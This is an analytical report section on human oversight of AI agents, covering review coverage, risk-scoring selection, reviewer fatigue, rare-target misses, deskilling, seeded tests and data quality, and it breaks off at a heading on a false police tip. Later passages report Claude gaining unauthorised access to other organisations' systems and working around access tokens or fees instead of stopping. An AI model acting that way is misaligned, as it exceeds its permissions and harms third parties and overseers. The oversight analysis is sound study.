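Many people who run agents would say that nobody should adopt the review policy assumed in the arithmetic above, because most actions are harmless and a person should see only the dangerous ones. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) likewise proposes that people review only work that is contested, crosses a boundary of authority or could have serious consequences. Coverage could then stay high while reviewers see a small part of what the agent does.

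The algebra allows this, because *r* counts harmful attempts and not actions. With a 90% catch rate, everything depends on how many of the 1,000 harmful attempts are among the actions that reviewers see:

| Actions reviewed each month | Coverage, *r* | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 | 100% | 100 |
| A random 28% | 28% | 750 |
| The riskiest 28%, if it contains half of the harmful attempts | 50% | 550 |
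| The riskiest 28%, if it contains 95% of them | 95% | 145 |

With good selection, six reviewers would do nearly as well as 22. If the organisation will accept 200 harms a month, the actions selected for review must include at least 89% of the harmful attempts.

Choosing which actions to review works best when the choice depends on the kind of action, so nobody has to guess whether a particular one is a mistake. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. In the invented deployment, that would be 1,600 a month, and one full-time reviewer could spend nearly six minutes on each. An organisation that reviewed nothing else would still have a person look at the actions it couldn't undo. But the estimate comes from Claude's classifications, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. A reversible action can also do lasting damage if nobody notices it in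 time, as when a supplier's bank details are changed and the next payment goes out before anyone corrects them.

For everything else, someone or something has to score the risk, usually a program that gives each action a number and sends those above a threshold to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested such a program on 125 actions by a programming agent. To send every dangerous action to a person, it had to send practically every safe one too. Raising the threshold from 10 to 35 out of 100 cut the share of safe actions sent to a person from 88% to 26%, but a higher threshold can also let more dangerous actions through. A stronger model did only modestly better.

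Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Real reviewers might agree more or less than this. Turan labelled the cases alone and deliberately chose hard ones, so the scorer would probably do better on ordinary office work. Still, the test shows that selection can fail on the actions where people most need it, and that an organisation has to decide what counts as risky before it can know its coverage.

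Selection can also miss harm that isn't visible in the action itself. A scorer that read the simulated asset manager's emails but not the clients' consent records would have rated every email safe.

An organisation can find out whether selection is missing harmful actions by having people check a random sample of the actions it skipped. In two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a model sent low-confidence outputs to experts, and people also checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. If the riskiest 28% of actions contains only half of the harmful attempts, the other 500 are among about 144,000 skipped actions. A sample of 660 then has a 90% chance of including at least one, and checking it takes 11 hours. If selection misses only 50, the same chance requires a sample of about 6,600, which takes 110 hours, or 12% of the six reviewers' time. Sampling can therefore reveal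 quickly that selection is failing badly, but confirming that it works well takes much longer. Both estimates assume that the person checking recognises the harm.

Selection also requires more skilled reviewers. If the easy cases never reach them, one minute per action is no longer realistic. At five minutes each, six reviewers can handle 5.6% of the agent's actions instead of 28%, so selection has to be much more precise to achieve the same coverage. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* itself warns that automation can leave people responsible for rare, difficult cases while removing the routine work that prepared them for those cases. An organisation may adopt selection because it can afford only a few inexperienced reviewers, but selection is the method that depends most on reviewers' experience.

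An organisation can also keep reviewers from being overwhelmed by limiting how much the agent does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, include among their concerns oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Six reviewers spending a minute on each action can look at 55,800 actions a month, 28 times the pilot's volume. Holding the agent at that level until more reviewers are trained would delay some of the savings, but reviewers would see every action, and the organisation would not have to guess which ones are dangerous.

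## How reviewers' attention declines

Reviewers who have time to examine every action may still stop doing so. This decline has at least four possible causes, though people tend to call it approval fatigue whatever the cause.

A reviewer can tire within a session, in which case a break helps. Over days or weeks, after hundreds of harmless requests, a reviewer can also get into the habit of approving the next one without examining it. This is approval fatigue in the strict sense, and a night's sleep doesn't remove it. Over months, a reviewer who no longer does the underlying work may lose the skill needed to recognise a mistake. A reviewer may also check less because the agent has proved reliable, which can be reasonable.

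All four can lower the catch rate, *c*, and they look much the same in a log of approvals. But they need different responses, because a break won't restore a lost skill and justified trust may need no remedy.

### Fatigue on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. The book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes his experiments, published in 1948, in which people watched a simulated radar display, known as the Clock Test, for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it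 came in the first 15.

People may miss more signals because they have become less able to tell them from the background (lower sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). In many experiments, sensitivity held steady while the criterion became stricter, perhaps because people had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity fell mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast stream of events or something to hold in memory. Approving an agent's actions can be demanding in all these ways. A wrong account number is easy to overlook, requests arrive quickly, and the reviewer has to remember what the user asked for.

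People detect a smaller share of signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. This is a reason to expect reviewers who skim every action to do worse than the shorter time per action alone would suggest.

Mackworth's half hour doesn't apply to every kind of checking. Most of these experiments used simple signals, such as a slightly brighter flash. In some experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, accuracy barely declined over several hours, although they missed signals throughout.

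### Why rare harms are easier to miss

Reviewers are also likely to catch a smaller share of harmful actions when such actions are rare, so making an agent safer can make its reviewers less effective.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those at airport security. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group suggested that people begin to give up each search sooner when they keep correctly answering that nothing is there.

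An improved agent creates similar conditions. If it makes a tenth as many harmful attempts as before, its reviewers have more reason to expect that the next request is harmless. They may then catch a smaller share of the harmful attempts than reviewers did in the pilot, even if they are the same people and just as conscientious.

A safer agent can still do less harm even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors, because it makes fewer of them. In 10,000 of Wolfe's images, searchers would miss 350 of 5,000 common targets but only 30 of 100 rare ones, so the number of misses would fall by more than 90% even though the miss rate more than quadrupled.

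Data from a smartphone game suggest that people miss a larger share of the things they're looking for when those things are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, in which players look for banned items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose reviewers followed the same pattern, and a better model cut one kind of mistake from just over 1% of requests to 0.1%. In 100,000 requests, reviewers would miss about 80 of the old model's 1,000 mistakes, compared with 73 of the new model's 100. The agent would do nearly as much harm as before, even though it made a tenth as many mistakes. This calculation is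 rough, because it applies averages for two broad groups of items to two particular frequencies, and because players face no real consequences when they miss an item. But it shows that an organisation can't assume its customers will get the full benefit of a better model.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity makes people worse at seeing targets. They asked 20 people to look for tools among everyday objects and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Among people without that key, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. Among people with the key, it rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that searchers had often seen the tool but answered too quickly. If reviewers make the same mistake, giving them a few seconds to take back an approval before the action runs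 would be an easy and useful safeguard.

Letting reviewers correct their answers probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. The experiment had only ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite later work in which a chance to correct answers did not remove the effect from difficult searches. Experts are susceptible too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary practice, where cancers are rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where they were common. An agent's harmful request often resembles a harmless one, so finding it seems closer to reading a mammogram than to spotting a hammer among toys. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, monitored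 the attention of 60 people as they searched and attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering. Reviewers who miss a request this way would have no mistake to remember, so a chance to correct their answers wouldn't help.

### What 1,053 testers approved

The most direct evidence about approval prompts comes from Anthropic's comparison of its automated check with human testers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they thought it was a coding study and didn't know it was about approvals. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

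Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, a good catch rate is very unlikely to have come out as 13.6% by chance. Fatigue can explain only part of the result. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on, before the rate fell to 5%, so they would have approved most of them even if their attention had not declined. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands from earlier work, not cared about the outcome, or not recognised the danger. The published results don't separate these explanations.

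Even the fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people early and late in a session. Those who get through more than 50 prompts in a session may simply click faster.

The setting probably made the catch rate lower than it would be in ordinary work, because a programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a command than a tester in a borrowed environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify making automatic checking the default, and its post gives neither the exact commands nor how the research company decided when to insert them. The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve obvious dangers at a very high rate, but weak evidence that a particular organisation's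 reviewers would catch only 13.6%.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence about their attention, since nearly all the prompts may deserve approval. In the invented pilot, where 0.5% of actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99.5%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which is more informative. They evidently read the plans, or at least have opinions about them. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

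### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each approval uses up some attention, asking for fewer approvals could make an agent safer. Turan explored this idea in June 2026 with a simulation. Suppose a reviewer can examine *C* actions before tiring and has a load of *ℓ* actions so far. In Turan's model, the catch rate is:

*c*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

The reviewer catches every harmful action until the load reaches *C*. Each action beyond *C* lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. For example, if *C* is 25 and the load is 50, the catch rate is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5.

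Turan applied this formula to the 125 programming actions that an AI model had scored for risk. The simulated reviewer saw only actions above a chosen score, and Turan varied that score to find the safest setting:

| Actions before the reviewer tires, *C* | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
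|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two thirds. These results come from a simulation by one author with no human reviewers, and Turan states that their shape follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire.

The result also depends on being able to choose which actions to skip. With *C* at 25, a reviewer who examines all 125 actions has an average catch rate of 48.5%, compared with 64.5% for one who examines only 80. Examining the 80 is safer only if they contain more than about 75% of the harmful attempts. Picked at random, they would contain about 64%, and reviewing everything would be better. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the harmful attempts they examine, so an extra review helps unless it tires the reviewer before a more dangerous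 action arrives.

An organisation shouldn't copy the figure of 64% or 72%. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions, about two thirds, as needing either a person's approval or an outright block. An office agent with an attempt rate of 0.5% presents a very different workload. The formula also has no term for rest, and it assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. But if people do tire in roughly this way, an unnecessary approval request takes up the reviewer's time and also reduces their attention to later requests.

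### Skills that reviewers no longer use

A well-rested reviewer who reads every request can still fail to see what is wrong with it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem among operators of industrial processes. Designers automate a process but keep an operator to watch it and take over when it fails. The operator then needs the skill to control the process by hand and a thorough understanding of the process to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people develop their understanding largely through practice and feedback. Automation removes both, so operators become less able to handle the emergencies they are there for.

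The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's further argument that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. This goes further than Mackworth's results, in which accuracy declined but didn't collapse. The argument about skill doesn't depend on the half-hour limit. For example, a clerk who has approved an agent's refunds for a year without processing any may forget which combinations of order and customer are unusual.

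The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors performed without this help after getting used to it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes their study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI.

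That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The review's main criticism is that the study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random. The patients may have differed between them, or detection may have varied with the season or declined for some other reason. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way, and it treats the result as an early signal.

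A later trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's change between the first and last phases was statistically significant.

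The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to an organisation that keeps using its agent. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase, one of them only 14, so a moderate loss is hard to rule out.

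Neither study measured how well people review AI actions. A doctor doing a colonoscopy searches for polyps directly, while a reviewer judges what an agent proposes. The studies support taking the possibility of skill loss seriously, but they don't show how much *c* will fall.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these concerns into a general argument against the way companies now build and deploy agents. Its main steps are:

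1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things. Neither testing beforehand nor checking finished work catches every mistake, so people have to supervise agents while they run.
2. Supervising well takes attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing.
3. Current agents make this difficult. Users have to do their own jobs while approving the agent's steps, and the agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than they can read them.
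4. Prolonged use of automation weakens people's attention, judgement and skill.

They conclude that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires, or in their words, "Oversight degrades the overseer." They add that this could also change the agent. If developers train it on approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making careful review even harder.

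The first three steps show that human approval is often a weak safeguard. The claim that it gets weaker with use depends on the fourth step, for which there is less evidence. Much of that evidence concerns people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, and some of it is programmers' own reports that they had trouble staying engaged. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe it as a potential one.

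They answer three alternative views. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some programmers already let an agent run and rely on tests to find its mistakes, which may be a sensible adaptation where the tests are good.

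Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree with the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they argue that people need the same failing attention to use an explanation, and that a convincing one can increase misplaced trust. Improving the screen also doesn't give a tired reviewer a break. These objections seem right. At Penda's clinics, for example, people often ignored a working tool until colleagues and managers followed up.

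The remaining view is that well-aligned agents will make human supervision unnecessary. The reply is that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if those preferences come from inattentive raters. These are strong arguments against abandoning oversight everywhere, but weaker ones against reducing it for a particular task on which an agent has a long, well-checked record.

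### When checking less is reasonable

Suppose an agent attempts harm once in 100,000 actions on some task. At $30 an hour, a one-minute review costs 50 cents, so reviewing every action would cost $50,000 for each harmful attempt that reviewers had a chance to catch. Those reviews are worth continuing if the harm would cost $1 million to repair, even though reviewers will almost never find anything, but not if it would cost $500.

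If an organisation has good reason to stop reviewing, it should say that it has stopped. If staff instead keep clicking "approve" without thinking, *c* is close to zero and the harm rate is close to the attempt rate, *p*. The records will still show a human approval for every action, and managers may wrongly credit the approvals with keeping harm low. They may then give the agent riskier work because they believe somebody is checking it. People may also trust an agent on new tasks because it did well on another, or keep trusting it after its model has changed.

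Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same, review times that don't increase with the complexity of the work, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. The signs are useful, but a quicker review may also reflect experience.

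### Rotation and larger decisions

Rotation means moving people to other work before their attention fails. The vigilance experiments suggest that turns of half an hour or less would avoid much of the decline, though they didn't test approvals. In another study described in the chapter on vigilance, soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty gradually became slower to detect targets. The researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour. None of this shows that an office with rotating reviewers has a higher catch rate than one without.

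Rotating reviewers mainly relieves fatigue. But a rested reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless requests still expects the next one to be harmless. If Anthropic's testers had swapped places every few minutes, their catch rate might have stayed at about 17%, which would still be poor.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, partly to preserve their skills. This is sensible in principle, but the Polish doctors already did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the fall reflected a real loss of skill, mixing the two kinds of work didn't prevent it.

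Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may do more to prevent habitual approval. A reviewer could approve a plan before the agent starts, or examine a complete batch of changes before they take effect, instead of approving ten steps separately. Requests would then arrive less often, and a larger share of them would be harmful. If 0.5% of actions are harmful and the mistakes are independent, about 5% of batches of ten contain at least one. A reviewer who expects to refuse one batch in 20 has more reason to look carefully than one who expects to refuse one action in 200.

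But the reviewer still has to find the bad action within the batch, and nobody seems to have measured whether people do this better than when they approve actions one at a time. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. Approving a plan also creates a risk that the agent will depart from it unchecked, unless the software limits the agent to what the plan allows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

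### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a known harmful item placed among real ones in a way that can't cause harm. It shows whether a reviewer still catches such items, and may also help the reviewer catch them by making them less rare. Many countries require airports to run similar tests on baggage screeners. Software inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, and if the screener spots it, immediately displays a message that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

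*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeding helps people detect real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added either 50 seeded displays with feedback or a block of 50 displays in which half had a T. In a later experiment with two possible targets, seeding raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms didn't increase significantly in either experiment.

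Seeding helped students find only the kind of target the researchers had seeded. When students searched for both T and O but saw only one of them in the seeded displays, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because seeding drew their eyes towards items that resembled the usual seeded target and did not make them inspect more of the display. Seeding an agent's work with wrongful refunds may therefore do nothing to help reviewers notice an email to the wrong client. An organisation would have to seed many kinds of harm and add new ones whenever the agent began to make new mistakes, but it can't seed a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

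Results from other experiments are more mixed. Chen and Howe used simple images and student-aged volunteers to compare seeding with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. For seeding, they had one person examine each real image and used the time saved for seeded ones, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. When the tumours were more realistic, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without, and they advised against a clinical trial. The study was small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, and two readers are harder to outperform than one.

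Bursts of frequent targets can help people find rare ones. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study of newly trained airport screeners, in which the improvement continued after threats became rare again. But Chen and Howe note that such effects tend to wear off within a few dozen images, so a single training day is unlikely to be enough.

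More false alarms may be acceptable when a refusal does little harm. The invented deployment had 1,000 harmful attempts among its 200,000 actions a month. If seeding raised the catch rate by 7.6 percentage points, as it did in Becker's experiment, reviewers would stop 76 more of them. If they also refused an extra 1% of harmless actions, they would make 1,990 more needless refusals, or about 26 for each additional harmful attempt they stopped. That many needless refusals would be worth accepting for large payments but not for filing notes.

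Seeding at the rate Becker used would be expensive. One seeded item for every five real ones would mean 40,000 extra reviews a month. At a minute each, they would take 667 hours, which is more than four full-time reviewers could do. An organisation could seed only the high-risk actions that it sends to people, or use far fewer seeded items, but the experiments don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

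Becker and colleagues list several simpler remedies that failed to remove the effect of rarity, including making people wait before they could answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. A delay before reviewers can click the approve button may therefore help less than its designers hope. Results conflict on whether adding a second reviewer helps. A second person helps most when the two people's misses are unrelated, but Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe's group in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

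## Data quality after the pilot

Two reviewers will miss the same mistake if they check it against the same out-of-date record. An organisation has to worry about two kinds of data. The agent acts on working records, such as customer accounts, invoices and patient files, and if these are poor it may attempt harmful actions more often. People may not find out about those attempts if there are also problems with the safety records they use to judge the agent, such as logs of refused requests, complaints and incident reports.

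### Working records outside the pilot

A pilot team usually picks a department whose files are in order, fills the gaps that stop the agent from running, and sets aside cases that nobody is sure how to handle. In wide deployment, the agent has to work with whatever records the organisation has. A customer's file may lack a country, so the agent assumes the most common one and charges the wrong tax. A supplier's file may still list a closed bank account. One office may write "hold" on an invoice to mean that it is in dispute, while another uses it to mean that a cheque is waiting at the front desk. Some cases will also be new to the agent, such as a refund request from the account holder's widow.

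Suppose the agent in the invented pilot attempts harm in 0.3% of its actions on complete records and in 5% of its actions on records missing a field. If 4% of the pilot's records were missing a field, the attempt rate, *p*, would be 0.96 × 0.3% + 0.04 × 5%, or about 0.5%. In an office where 20% of records are missing a field, the rate would be 1.24%. Harm would be about two and a half times as frequent, even with the same agent and equally careful reviewers. The reviewers may also miss a larger share of the attempts, because they often have only the same incomplete record to consult.

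An agent can have wrong information about its own surroundings too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that come with released versions, so the false information was not the only problem. A similar mistake could happen in an office if somebody tells an agent that a live database is a test copy.

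Voroshilov's simulated agent broke different rules when given different records, but Voroshilov had invented both sets of records. The better measurements come from medicine, where the systems mostly make predictions rather than take actions.

### Sepsis alerts and eye photographs

The sepsis model that missed 67% of cases came from Epic, which sells health record software. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model flagged 843 of them. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays in total, so only about one in eight alerted stays involved sepsis. When a random patient with sepsis was compared with a random patient without it, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Epic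 had reported 76% to 83%, and chance would give 50%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients or records.

Other sepsis systems have done better, so Epic's model is not evidence that such systems fail wherever hospitals deploy them. Liu and colleagues cite some that led to more treatment and worked at a second location. They also cite one whose introduction was followed by a fall in deaths, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements in care as the cause.

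Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, rejected photographs of the retina that were too poor to grade. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examines its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms that they couldn't fully darken. The system rejected 393 of the 1,838 images (21%) from the first six months, and patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere. Measuring accuracy only on the graded images would not have counted these rejections.

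The system later did well in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports on more than 7,600 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists.

Rejecting a poor photograph is inconvenient but fairly safe, whereas an agent that lacks what it needs doesn't always stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude needed data that was available only with an access token or for a fee, and worked around the restriction. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviour in that report followed this pattern. When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it found a way round the obstacle instead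 of stopping. If an agent with this tendency encounters a missing field, it may not just guess wrongly but search for the value somewhere it has no permission to look.

### One hospital group's records

Records can vary a good deal even within one organisation. Marteau, Hornback and colleagues (2025), in *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data*, examined the research database of Shriners Children's, which runs more than 20 hospitals in North America. They moved the database to a newer version of a standard format and ran automated quality checks before and after. The share of checks passed rose from 84.78% to 88.88%, so about one in nine still failed, partly because some entries were in the wrong table, such as an observation listed among the procedures.

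Two of the study's findings matter more for an agent than the overall score. The completeness of records differed between hospitals, which suggests that a pilot at a hospital with complete records would give too good an impression of the others. The hospitals had also switched from ICD-9 medical codes to ICD-10 in 2015, and only about half of the older procedure codes shared a standard translation with a newer one. An agent whose instructions used the newer codes might therefore overlook a child's earlier operation.

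Untidy codes don't always matter, though. When Marteau and colleagues trained models to predict which patients had a psychiatric diagnosis, standardising the codes made practically no difference. The average score was 71.3% with the original codes and 70.0% with the standardised ones, on the same scale as the 63% for Epic's model.

The study didn't test an agent, and its checks mostly concerned the form of the data. The researchers had no access to the original records, so they couldn't tell whether the entries were true, such as whether a correctly formatted date of birth in the right column belonged to that child or another.

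### Mammography in ordinary use

AI support for reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, has kept its benefit in ordinary use much better than Epic's model did. The best evidence is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which only one radiologist read most of the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

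Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some of them might never have caused harm. A stricter test is how many women develop cancer between screenings, since those are often cancers that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues published that result in January 2026. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that such cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a clear result.

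Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, had already reported on 12 German sites where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Among about 460,000 women, they estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. In Denmark's national program, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after it adopted AI, with fewer false positives, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The three countries used AI in different ways, so dividing the German gain by the Swedish one wouldn't show how much of the benefit was retained, but the benefit didn't disappear outside a trial.

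Standardised images are probably a large part of the reason. A binding German guideline requires the same four images of every woman, two of each breast. The developers had also set the software's thresholds using earlier images from German screening, so wide use brought few surprises, even with machines from five manufacturers. In a Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, 94.7% of 272,008 mammograms had adequate image data, whereas the Thai clinics' system could grade only 79% of its photographs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the mammography system's task was much easier.

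The German radiologists also knew how to do the work without AI, and they were trained on the software before they used it. The software marked some images as normal in advance, but warned of a suspicious area only after a radiologist had read the image and found nothing. It gave this warning in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists using the software also found 20 cancers in images it had marked as normal. The software and the radiologists each caught some cancers the other had missed, which would have been less likely if the radiologists had just followed the software.

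The German figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment, because nobody assigned the images at random. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the images marked as normal, then switched to other software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, an increase of about 8%. They also called back more women for further tests with AI, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, but after adjustment they called back slightly fewer. The researchers tested their method on simulated data and in several other ways, and it held up, but the 17.6% increase still depends on it.

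More than half of the additional cancers in Germany were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never becomes dangerous. The researchers won't know for some years whether fewer women went on to develop cancer between screenings. Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study and monitored the software's predictions throughout. The researchers acknowledge that the radiologists, who were new to the software, may behave differently as they get used to it.

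### How safety records thin out

Screening programs also have a good record of their mistakes, which most organisations lack. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer, and many missed cancers show up within a few years, when researchers can trace them back to the original image. If an AI agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, the organisation may have no comparable way to find out.

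Even in screening, the record depends on people checking the images. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images that the software marked as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer images to read, and the estimated detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. That may well be a worthwhile trade-off. But screening would have missed those 20 cancers, and the program's records would have shown no cancers among the images marked as normal until some of the women became ill.

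The same thing happens when people review an agent less carefully. In a pilot, an organisation learns about the agent's mistakes mostly from the requests that reviewers refuse. If reviewers stop reading the requests, they refuse fewer of them, and the agent seems to be improving.

After the pilot, offices are also less likely to record harms. In a pilot, somebody may check that each refund reached the right person. A busy office will probably hear about a wrong refund only if the customer complains, and customers seldom complain about receiving too much. A clerk who notices the mistake may fix it without filing an incident report, especially if the report would take longer than the fix or might lead to blame. Offices may also record the same event differently. If one calls it an "agent error", another calls it an "adjustment" and a third doesn't record it, the first will look the most dangerous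 because it keeps the best records.

### The false tip to the police

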